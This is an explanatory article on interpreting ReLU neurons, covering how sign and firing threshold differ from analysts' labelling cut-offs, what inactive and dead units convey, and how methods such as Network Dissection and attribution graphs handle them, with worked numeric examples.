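# Activation sign and threshold in interpreting ReLU neurons

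## What does a ReLU unit compute, and what do its sign and threshold decide?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a basic building block of artificial neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network stacks many such units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network performs a task, such as telling dogs from cats in photographs.

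Nobody chooses by hand what a particular unit responds to, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. Much of this work studies one unit at a time. Researchers show the network many images, note which ones make the unit fire, and name what those images have in common. A ReLU unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and fires when the result is positive, so the constant sets how large the weighted sum must be for the unit to fire. Inputs can push the result down as well as up, but the output is zero whenever the result is negative, so it doesn't show how far below zero the inputs pushed it.

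### One unit, step by step

A unit, in what follows, is one neuron of a network or one channel of a convolutional layer (a channel applies the same weights at every position of an image, so it yields a map of values instead of a single value). Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the computation in two steps, which for a single unit come to:

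z = w·x + b

a = max(0, z)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The weighted sum w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The unit's pre-activation is z, and its activation is a, the only value later layers receive from it. A unit is active on an input when z is above zero and inactive otherwise. Sudjianto and colleagues count z = 0 as active, but the output is zero either way.

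*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the value before the ReLU. When a ReLU unit is described as having a "negative activation", that value is a pre-activation.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of −1, so that z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1. Both inputs come from earlier ReLU units, so neither is ever negative.

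| Input (x1, x2) | Weighted sum w·x | Pre-activation z | Output | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | active |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 3 | 3 | active |
| (0, 1) | −3 | −4 | 0 | inactive |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | inactive |

With x2 at 0, raising x1 from 1 to 2 raises the unit's output from 1 to 3. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 stays at 2 lowers the pre-activation from 3 to 0, so the unit outputs 0. The effect of x1 is usually called excitation, and the effect of x2 inhibition.

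The last two rows have the same output, so the output alone doesn't show that the pre-activation is 0 at (2, 1) and −4 at (0, 1). At (2, 1), any increase in x1 would make the unit fire, while at (0, 1), x1 would have to rise from 0 to more than 2.

How much x2 lowers the output also depends on x1. From (2, 0) to (2, 1), the output drops by 3, the full size of x2's weight. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), the pre-activation also drops by 3, from 1 to −2, but the output drops by only 1 because it cannot go below zero. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at zero.

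### What the weights fix and what the bias fixes

Since z is above zero exactly when w·x is greater than −b, the number −b is the unit's firing threshold. In the example, the threshold is 1. The weighted sum at (2, 1) only equals 1, so the unit does not fire.

The weights are an arrow in the space of inputs, and w·x is how far an input lies along that arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length. In the example, the arrow points towards higher x1 and lower x2. Its length is √13, about 3.6, so an input must lie more than 1/3.6, or about 0.28, along the arrow for the unit to fire. The boundary is the line 2·x1 − 3·x2 = 1. When x2 is zero, x1 must exceed 0.5, and this limit rises by 1.5 for each unit increase in x2.

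Changing the bias shifts this border without rotating it. With a bias of −5 instead of −1, the unit would have the same weights but would output zero for both (1, 0) and (2, 0). A positive bias would put the threshold below zero, so the unit would fire even on an input of all zeros.

The sign of z therefore determines whether the unit is active. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z, which is a linear function of the inputs; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The list of active and inactive units across a network is called the activation pattern, and it differs from one region of inputs to another.

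Comparing raw biases between units is not very informative, because the effect of a bias depends on the size of the weights. If both weights and the bias of the example are multiplied by ten, the weights go from 2 and −3 to 20 and −30, and the firing threshold goes from 1 to 10. The unit still fires on exactly the same inputs. Its outputs are ten times as large, but the next layer can cancel this by dividing its weights on those outputs by ten.

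### Two things called a threshold

Interpretability papers also use "threshold" to mean the labelling cut-off, which is how strong a unit's activation must be for an analyst to say that the unit "responds to lamps", for example. The analyst chooses this cut-off, and it plays no part in the network's computation.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), for example, matches units of image classifiers with concepts that people have marked in a large collection of pictures, such as objects, textures and colours. For each unit, it sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the pictures. Positions above the threshold count as the unit's response, and the method compares them with the areas marked "lamp", "crosswalk" and so on. Everything below the threshold, including much ordinary positive activation, counts as no response.

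Suppose an analyst sets a cut-off of 2 for the example unit. Its output of 3 on the input (2, 0) then counts as a response, but its output of 1 on (1, 0) does not, even though the unit is active and sends a signal onwards in both cases. Moving the cut-off changes only the description of the unit, whereas moving the firing threshold changes what the network does.

Bau and colleagues set each unit's cut-off as a percentage, keeping the top 0.5% of its activations. This accounts for the arbitrary scale of activations, because multiplying the unit's weights and bias by ten leaves the same positions in the top 0.5%. With a fixed cut-off such as 2, the same change could select more positions. The analyst still has to choose the percentage, and no property of the ReLU singles out 0.5%.

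### Why study single units at all?

A single unit may not mean anything on its own. A layer of 256 units outputs 256 numbers, and any 256 linearly independent combinations of the units would describe the same output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used several methods of analysis and found no difference between individual units in the high layers and random combinations of them. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

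Bau and colleagues tested this numerically four years later. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. Later layers could undo the rotation, so the rotated version classifies exactly as well as the original. But the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%, and it fell less under partial rotations. On this measure, the network's own units are much better places to look for concepts than random directions.

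The usual explanation is the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if a layer is purely linear, you can rotate it and counter-rotate the next without changing the network's output, so no direction is special. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately, as do GELU and SiLU, the smoother functions common in language models. They call the result a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture somewhat favors features that line up with the units.

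In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified which linear changes to a ReLU layer's pre-activations a second linear change after the ReLU can always undo. The only such changes are reordering the units, multiplying each by a positive number, and combinations of the two. Flipping a unit's sign can't always be undone, because the ReLU discards different information after the flip. For example, pre-activations of −4 and 0 both become 0. If their signs are flipped first, they become 4 and 0, and no later layer can produce that difference from two zeros. Rotations mix units and lose information in the same way.

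They then repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, a later image classifier. In the ordinary version, rotation reduced the number of units that matched a concept, as it had in AlexNet. When they removed the ReLU at the output of the network's residual blocks and retrained it, rotation no longer changed the number of matches at those outputs. This is decent evidence that the ReLU makes the units special, but the altered network had far fewer concept-matching units in any orientation, which left less room for a drop.

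An early study by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, relates the sign of a unit's pre-activation to how interpretable the unit is. The pre-activations of three units can have eight combinations of signs. When all three are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and when all are negative, it sets them all to zero. In three of the remaining cases, exactly one unit is positive, and that unit alone carries whatever the layer passes on about the input. Klindt and colleagues reasoned that units which are often active while others are silent should be easier to interpret. As they expected, units whose activity more closely followed the average of the other units tended to have lower interpretability scores.

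A program, rather than people, scores each unit by measuring how similar its five most activating images look to one another. The main analyses cover one early layer of a ResNet-50 for small images. The same work found directions across several units that scored higher than the units themselves. So the result gives a reason why some units are cleaner than others, but it doesn't show that units are the best thing to study.

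### When features outnumber units

Superposition is the main reason features can fail to align with individual units. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. A unit that responds to several unrelated features, such as cars and cats, is called polysemantic, and superposition is the leading explanation for such units.

The firing threshold can remove false signals caused by other features. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with five ReLU output units. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged the five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon whose corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a feature that is present alone gives its own output unit a weighted sum of 1, the two neighbouring units about 0.31 each,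 and the other two about −0.81 each. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero without needing a bias, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false signals of 0.31. The correct unit then outputs 0.69, which slightly larger weights and a correspondingly more negative bias can restore to 1.

The trained networks did acquire negative biases of this kind. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved that the method works much more generally. For features that are either present or absent, a small negative bias and a ReLU recover exactly which ones are present with high probability, provided that the feature directions are well spread out and few features are present at once. In a layer of d dimensions with n features, the average number present can be as high as the order of d/log n. The proof concerns an idealised model, and real networks are messier. Still, it gives one reason for a trained unit to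 have a threshold above zero, which is that weak sums often come from interference by other features.

Superposition led many researchers, especially those who study language models, to stop interpreting individual units and train sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal state using a large dictionary of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. A latent usually has its own ReLU or similar threshold, so the distinction between pre-activation and output applies to it too.

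Recent work gives new reasons to study individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions of language models in terms of units are as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about a hundred units are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate what a layer does to its input. They found that many dictionary features were close copies of single units. These copies were a minority of the features, but in late layers they accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity.

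Units still do worse than dictionary features in some tests. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the dictionary feature and the unit that best detected it. The feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, while the unit almost never did. They also found that units were about as easy to interpret as dictionary features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly harder when weaker activations were included. Whether a unit is judged to have one meaning therefore depends partly on the activation cut-off used for labelling.

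### The standard tools and what they assume

Analysts explain units mainly with three tools. The simplest is collecting the most activating examples. An analyst runs a large dataset through the network and looks at the inputs that give the unit its highest values. Feature visualization by maximization instead builds an input, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's value. Attribution scores how much each part of a given input, or each earlier unit, raised or lowered a chosen value. A common method multiplies each input by the rate at which the value changes with that input. For the pre-activation in the example, this gives 2·x1 and −3·x2.

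Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, observe that nearly every method in use relies on inputs that strongly excite the unit. Attribution can in principle be run on any input, but it is mostly used on images that excite the unit, to show which region is responsible. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, write that these methods are based on the assumption that a unit's meaning lies in what is present in the input and makes the unit fire. They add that many attribution methods keep only the size of a score and drop its sign, so a part of the image that inhibited the unit looks the same as one that excited it.

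The assumption causes little error for a unit with no important negative weights, but the example unit has one, on x2. Of the four inputs in the table, (2, 0) activates the unit most. Maximization would push x1 as high as possible and x2 down to zero. Attribution at (2, 0) gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 0, because x2 is zero there. Someone using any of these three tools would conclude that the unit detects x1 and would miss x2, although x2 has the weight with the larger magnitude.

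## Does an inactive unit carry any information?

Attribution at (2, 0) misses the example unit's negative weight on x2 because x2 is zero there. Raising x2 to 2 lowers the pre-activation to −3 and makes the unit inactive, so an analyst who looks only at outputs has no activation to explain and still misses the weight. On a typical input, about half or more of a ReLU network's units are inactive.

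### The case for "no"

A later layer multiplies each output it receives by a weight, so an output of zero contributes nothing. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.1 and a unit with a pre-activation of −10 both output zero, so they have the same effect on later layers. Deleting a unit would not change the network's result on any input where the unit is inactive.

The gradient through an inactive unit is also zero. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. The slope of max(0, z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, and this slope multiplies the gradient along every path through the unit. Attribution methods that multiply inputs by gradients therefore assign no credit or blame to a path through an inactive unit. In training, an input that leaves a unit inactive provides no gradient for adjusting that unit's weights.

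This leaves something out, as a network with two hidden units shows. Unit A is the example unit, with z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, and unit B has z = x1 + x2 − 1. The network's output y is A's output plus twice B's output.

| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activation of A | Pre-activation of B | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | −3 | 3 | 6 |

At (2, 2), only B is active, and the gradient of y with respect to x2 is 2. Multiplying by the input gives x2 a score of 4, as if x2 accounted for 4 of the output of 6. Yet setting x2 to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 6 to 5, because B's contribution falls by 4 but A becomes active again and adds 3. The score is correct for very small changes around (2, 2), but it overstates the effect of removing x2, and the whole error comes from the inactive unit.

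### The activation pattern selects a linear map

The effect of A's state on the network follows from a short derivation. Write the pre-activations of a hidden layer as z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights of all its units and b their biases. Let D be a square matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit, a 0 for each inactive unit, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying z by D keeps the positive pre-activations and removes the rest, so the layer's output is Dz. With output weights v and an output bias c:

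y = vD(Wx + b) + c = (vDW)x + (vDb + c)

As long as the activation pattern stays the same, D is constant, and so are both brackets. The network is then a single linear map plus a constant. A different pattern gives a different D and usually a different map. For the network of A and B, there are four:

| Active units | Output y | Effect on y of raising x2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4·x1 − x2 − 3 | −1 |
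| A only | 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1 | −3 |
| B only | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | +2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

When both units are active, raising x2 lowers the output. Once A is off, raising x2 raises the output, even though A contributes zero and nothing about B has changed.

Sudjianto and colleagues prove the general version, with one such matrix per layer. Each activation pattern has its own linear model, which holds on a convex region of inputs with flat boundaries. Their example network has two inputs, a first hidden layer of two units and a second of four. The six units allow 64 combinations of on and off, but only 22 occur. In one region, both first-layer units are inactive, and the output is constant because the first layer passes on no information about the input.

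An inactive unit's weights drop out of the linear map, and the zero it outputs indicates only that its weighted sum did not exceed the threshold. How much information this carries depends on how often the unit fires. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so if a unit is inactive on half of all inputs, its inactivity carries one bit, as much as its firing. If it is inactive on 99% of inputs, its inactivity carries about 0.014 bits and its firing about 6.6. The usual practice of studying only firing therefore loses little information on average for units that rarely fire, although their inactivity can still matter a great deal on particular inputs.

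Deep networks can have so many activation patterns that nearly every input has its own, which makes the exact linear maps hard to compare. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) addresses this by training a student network with one hidden layer to imitate the deep one. It records only which of the student's hidden units are on or off for each input, groups similar patterns into a small number of regimes, and fits a linear model in each. When comparing patterns, it gives a mismatch more weight if the unit is active on the input, but it still counts mismatches on inactive units.

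Across six datasets, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy competitive with an earlier method that groups inputs by their hidden-layer values. So the on/off pattern seems to be enough for grouping inputs. But this is limited evidence about the pattern's content, because the linear models also receive the input features and do most of the predicting.

### What turned the unit off?

An inactive unit is below its threshold because of something present in the input or missing from it. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019) argue in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* that looking for patterns that deactivate units is as meaningful as looking for patterns that activate them. On photographs from ImageNet, an average of 48% of the units in the classifier VGG16 were inactive. The average was 83% in a small convolutional network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST,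 and 81% when the network was trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10.

These counts treat each position of a convolutional channel as a separate unit. Szymanski and colleagues also define a unit as inactive if max pooling discards its output (max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values). The small network pools after both of its convolutional layers, so its high figures may include units with positive pre-activations.

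The gradient of an inactive unit's output is zero, so their method uses the gradient of its pre-activation, which usually isn't. For a given input, the states of the units in earlier layers fix a linear map from the pixels to any later unit's pre-activation, whether or not that unit is active. The map consists of a weight for every pixel, plus a constant.

Szymanski and colleagues then divide the pre-activation among the pixels. They find the nearest point c at which the pre-activation is zero, and score each pixel by subtracting its value at c from its actual value and multiplying the difference by its weight. For the example unit at (0, 1), the pre-activation is −4 and c is about (0.62, 0.08). The scores are about −1.23 for x1 and −2.77 for x2, which add up to −4.

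The score for x1 is odd, since x1 is zero at this input and has a positive weight. It follows from the formula, which multiplies z by the input's squared weight and divides by the sum of all the squared weights. Every nonzero score therefore has the same sign as z. When the unit is inactive, every input with a nonzero weight gets a negative score, even if it excites the unit. The scores show in which direction the threshold lies, but they don't distinguish an input that pushed the unit down from one that failed to push it up.

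To describe a whole layer, Szymanski and colleagues put the scores of its units into a table and apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into patterns ordered by how much of it each accounts for. They do this separately for active and inactive units. For two hidden layers of the small network trained on CIFAR10, they show the three strongest patterns for a handful of images. They report that the patterns from inactive units show fine details of the features and regions the network is sensitive to.

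This evidence is visual, and they present the importance of the inactive side as a hypothesis. To check whether their pictures depend on what a network has learned, they compared a trained network with an untrained one and one trained on random labels. But they checked only the output layer, where the strongest pattern hardly depended on training and seemed to echo the input image. They didn't run the same check on hidden layers, so some of the fine detail on the inactive side could come from the photographs themselves.

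### How far below the threshold

A negative pre-activation also shows how far the input would have to move for the unit to fire. At (0, 1), where the pre-activation is −4, x1 must rise by more than 2 to switch on the example unit. At (0, 0), where it is −1, x1 must rise by more than 0.5. If both inputs can change, the shortest distance to the threshold is the absolute value of the pre-activation divided by the length of the weight vector, √13. That distance is 0.28 at (0, 0) and 1.11 at (0, 1).

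The division matters when comparing units, because raw pre-activations, like raw biases, grow with the size of the weights. In deeper layers, the distance to the threshold in pixels is only an estimate, because a change large enough to switch on the unit may also switch units in earlier layers on or off, and then a different linear map applies.

The network does not use this distance on the given input, but an analyst can use it as information about what the network would do on nearby inputs.

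The distance below threshold does not show why the unit is inactive. At (1, 1), x1 contributes 2, x2 contributes −3 and the bias −1, so the pre-activation is −2. At (0, 1/3), the pre-activation is also −2, but x1 contributes nothing, and x2 and the bias contribute −1 each. If x2 drops to zero, the unit fires in the first case, because x2 was cancelling the contribution from x1, but stays inactive in the second. Finding a unit's least activating inputs therefore doesn't necessarily reveal what suppresses it when something else excites it. For this reason, Hamblin and colleagues built maximally tense images that excite and suppress the unit at once.

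### Recovering the discarded half

If the size of a negative pre-activation is useful for the task, a network can keep it by using a second unit. Take a unit with pre-activation z and add a twin with all weights and the bias reversed, so that its pre-activation is −z. At most one of the two is active on any input, and the difference between their outputs is z:

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

The twin of the example unit has the pre-activation −2·x1 + 3·x2 + 1. At (0, 1), the example unit outputs 0 and its twin outputs 4. The next layer can subtract the twin's output from the example unit's output to recover −4, the example unit's pre-activation.

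Trained networks do something similar. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) compared each filter (a channel's set of weights) in AlexNet with the filter most nearly opposite to it. Far more filters in the first layer had a close opposite than random filters would, though the tendency weakened in deeper layers. They interpreted this as the network using extra filters to preserve information that the ReLU would otherwise discard, and proposed an activation function that outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z) from one set of weights. Networks with this function recognised images better with fewer trainable parameters, which supports their interpretation, at least for early layers.

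Real pairs need not have exactly opposite biases. If both units have thresholds above zero, both are inactive for a band of small weighted sums, and the network loses the value within that band. An analyst who wants to know what a unit's inactivity means should still look for another unit with roughly opposite weights, because that unit's activation may carry the values that the first unit doesn't.

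### Dead units

A unit that is inactive on one input may be active on another, but a dead unit is inactive on every input in the training data. Its inactivity therefore carries no information about any of those inputs, and removing the unit doesn't change the network's outputs on them.

In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call a unit "inactive" if it outputs zero on the whole training set, and "dead" if it becomes inactive and stays so. They counted such units while training a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional channels, on CIFAR10. The number jumped early in training, and few of the units recovered. More units died at high learning rates.

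The zero gradient explains why recovery is rare. While a unit is active on some inputs, training keeps changing its weights, and a step can push it below the threshold on all of them. It then has no gradient to bring it back, though it can still revive if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. In a test on small networks, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues replaced the usual training steps with noise. When the noise was zero for dead units, as ordinary gradients are, about as many units died as in normal training. Far fewer died with Gaussian noise, which also changed the weights of dead units.

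An analyst should check a unit over a whole dataset before drawing conclusions from its inactivity. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues count a whole convolutional channel as one unit, so a channel is dead only if it outputs zero at every position of every image. A network with no dead units can still be inactive at most of its positions on a given photograph, as in the counts by Szymanski and colleagues.

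### Inactive features in attribution graphs

In sparse dictionaries for language models, almost all features are inactive at any one time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries whose features replace the computation of a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that contain its ordinary units. The largest dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Each feature uses a JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold and then outputs the full pre-activation.

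An attribution graph is a diagram, built from the active features, of how the model arrived at its next token on a particular prompt. Each arrow between two features has a strength equal to the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later one. An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing arrows would have zero strength. The graph leaves out these features, which keeps it small enough to read.

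Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, because a feature's inactivity can be the key step. For example, Haiku has features that promote a "can't answer" response, and features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer in a particular case, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

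An analyst can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but must first know which of the tens of millions to add. Most are inactive because they are unrelated to the text. In the "can't answer" case, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. This works when the analyst already suspects which difference matters.

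They also suggest looking for inactive features that are one ablation away from being active, which requires no such suspicion. Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero. For the example unit at (2, 2), ablating x2 raises the pre-activation from −3 to 3, so the search would find the unit. At (0, 1), ablating x2 only raises it from −4 to −1, so the search would correctly skip the unit, since nothing was exciting it. But the search would also miss a unit suppressed by two features if either is strong enough to keep it inactive by itself. With an excitation of 4 and two inhibitory contributions of −6, removing one inhibitory contribution leaves the sum at −2.

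Inactive features also complicate tests of the graphs. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean the same order. They note that mismatches may occur because initially inactive features switch on and dampen the effect. In the two-unit network above, unit A switches on in this way when x2 drops to zero and makes up for most of the loss.

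One might hope to avoid the problem by reading the weights between features directly, since weights exist whether or not a feature is active. With millions of features sharing the same space, however, many pairs have a large weight between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by checking how often the two features are active together. One of their scores multiplies the weight V from feature i to feature j by an average of feature i's activation that counts inputs in proportion to how active j is:

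score = V × E[ai·aj] / E[aj]

Here ai and aj are the activations of the two features, and E is the average over a large body of text. If feature i always prevents feature j from firing, the product ai·aj is zero on every input, and so is the score. More complete suppression makes the connection harder to detect with this filter.

They examined the weights of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and provisionally treated a weight as unused if its two features were never active together. They note that this isn't strictly right for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be what keeps the two features from being active together. Large negative weights were indeed especially rare among pairs that were active together. Co-activation counts can't be used to distinguish accidental weights from genuine inhibition, because both would produce the same pattern.

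### Latents that drop out

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) examined pre-activations to find out whether inactive latents were suppressed or had narrowly failed to fire. The researchers gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel." and then added up to five adjectives in a row. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun became inactive, whereas if latents were independent labels, a yellow shovel should keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

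They put each of these lost latents in the near-zero regime if its pre-activation was between −θ and θ, and in the negative regime if it was below −θ. For JumpReLU dictionaries, θ was the learned threshold, so the near-zero regime included latents whose pre-activation was positive but below the threshold. For other dictionaries, they set θ to 0.1.

The main results are for lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. At the noun, about 80% of them were near zero and only a few were negative. Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents at this position mostly fade out, with little active suppression. The pattern was similar in most dictionaries for larger Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all of these latents were negative, and in GPT-2 Small few were either near zero or negative.

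Some of the disagreement between models may come from the choice of θ. Bolik and colleagues call their value of 0.1 a pragmatic choice and justify it with an argument about angles between directions. But a pre-activation also grows with the length of the model's state vector, so the same band can be wide for one model and narrow for another.

The near-zero result is also compatible with more inhibition than their conclusion suggests. At (2, 1), the example unit's pre-activation is in the near-zero regime because inhibition by x2 lowered it from 3 to 0. Inhibition could likewise bring a latent that was active on "shovel" to just below its threshold on "yellow shovel".

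Bolik and colleagues tested one form of such interference by adding randomly chosen latent directions to the model's state at the noun. In some layers of the Gemma models, this turned off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the losses from real adjectives grew towards the later layers, while those from random directions occurred mainly in early and middle layers, so overlap between latents probably explains only part of the loss. Separating inhibition from fading would require splitting each lost latent's pre-activation into its positive and negative contributions and comparing these with and without the adjective.

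## How strongly must a unit fire before it counts as responding to a concept?

Bolik and colleagues had to choose a band around zero to define when a latent had narrowly failed to fire. Methods that label units with concepts involve a similar choice at the high end of the range. A unit's activation can be any number from zero upwards, whereas people mark a concept such as "lamp" as either present or absent. Most methods therefore set a labelling cut-off and look for the concept that best matches the activations above it. Moving the cut-off can change which concept matches best.

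### How Network Dissection picks a label

To compare the top 0.5% of a unit's activations with the marked concepts, Bau and colleagues first had to enlarge the unit's map of activations, which is coarser than the image. They filled in the values between positions by interpolation. Their measure of agreement is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (positions in both sets) / (positions in at least one set)

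The IoU divides the number of positions in both sets by the number in at least one, with both counts taken over the whole dataset. An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two sets of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their positions.

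Suppose a dataset has only eight positions and three marked concepts:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | yes | yes | | | | | | yes |
| Table | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Window | | | | | | | yes | yes |

With a cut-off of 5, the unit responds at positions 1 and 2. Lamp occurs at positions 1, 2 and 8, so its IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. Table scores 1/5, or 0.2. With a cut-off of 2, the unit responds at positions 1 to 5. Lamp drops to 2/6, or 0.33, and table rises to 4/5, or 0.8. Lowering the cut-off therefore changes the unit from a lamp detector to a table detector, without any change to the network.

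Bau and colleagues found that changing the IoU threshold from 0.04 changed the number of detectors but not the order in which networks ranked. This check didn't test the activation cut-off. They also asked people whether the labels fitted. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But the raters saw only the 15 image patches that activated each unit most, so their ratings don't show whether the labels fit weaker activations.

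### Formulas instead of single concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the cut-off and the IoU but allowed labels to be logical formulas. Their search starts with the highest-scoring single concepts. It combines each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten highest-scoring results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses logical formulas of concepts to describe the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and stadiums but excludes football fields and railings, has an IoU of 0.17, so the unit seems to respond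 to most kinds of sports field.

Part of the gain comes from length alone, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same positions. The search can also miss the best formula, since it keeps only a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, but only for one range of activations. Another range may have a different best formula.

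Mu and Andreas set the cut-off at zero for a language model, counting a unit as responding whenever it was active. The model classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas labelled only ReLU units that were active on at least 500 of 10,000 pairs, and many of these units followed crude cues. One, for example, tends to fire when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second doesn't, which the model treats as a sign of contradiction.

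### What NOT means in a label

About one in twelve of the 128 image units that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand had a label that narrows one concept by excluding another, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". NOT removes the positions marked with a concept, here blue, from the set that the formula covers. The search only compares sets of positions, so such a label does not show that blue suppresses the unit.

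In the eight-position example with a cut-off of 2, "lamp OR table" covers positions 1 to 5 and position 8, which gives an IoU of 5/6. Adding "AND NOT window" removes position 8 and raises the IoU to 1. The label and its score would be the same whether the unit outputs zero at position 8 because the lamp there is too faint or because the window cancelled a strong excitation.

With a cut-off at the top 0.5%, a unit can be active even at the excluded positions. For example, it could respond strongly to blue water, at a level it exceeds at 1% of positions. That level is still below the cut-off, so adding "NOT blue" would improve the label. The label would then mean only that blue water falls short of the unit's strongest activations, and the blue might well have raised the unit's activation.

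The search can also miss real suppression. If sky strongly suppresses a lamp unit but people never marked sky and lamp at the same position, "lamp AND NOT sky" covers exactly the same positions as "lamp". Adding the exclusion doesn't improve the match, so the search doesn't record the suppression.

Hesse and colleagues make the same point, that NOT in these labels reflects a lack of overlap with a concept's mask and doesn't establish that the concept suppresses the unit. To show that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, one has to add the concept to an input and see the activation fall. They later did this for such labels using image patches.

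A formula can match a unit well without explaining what the unit does. One unit in the language model has a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Its IoU is 0.586, several times higher than for the unit that follows the word "man", yet Mu and Andreas describe its role as unclear. Almost any pair of sentences satisfies the formula, so a unit that fires on more than half of the pairs will match it fairly well whatever its role. "Sleeping" and "nobody" plausibly suppress the unit, because they are the words most typical of contradictions in the dataset and the unit's output counts against the answer "contradiction", but it would take an experiment to show that the excluded words lower its activation.

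### How much do weaker activations matter?

A high cut-off would do little harm if a unit affected the network mainly through its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether this is true of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They zeroed one channel at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of prediction error) changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. They averaged the two changes to get the channel's impact on that image. They ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the absolute impacts.

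| Images with the highest activation | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| top 15 | 0.26% |
| top 100 | 1.5% |
| top 1,000 | 10% |
| top 5,000 | 31% |
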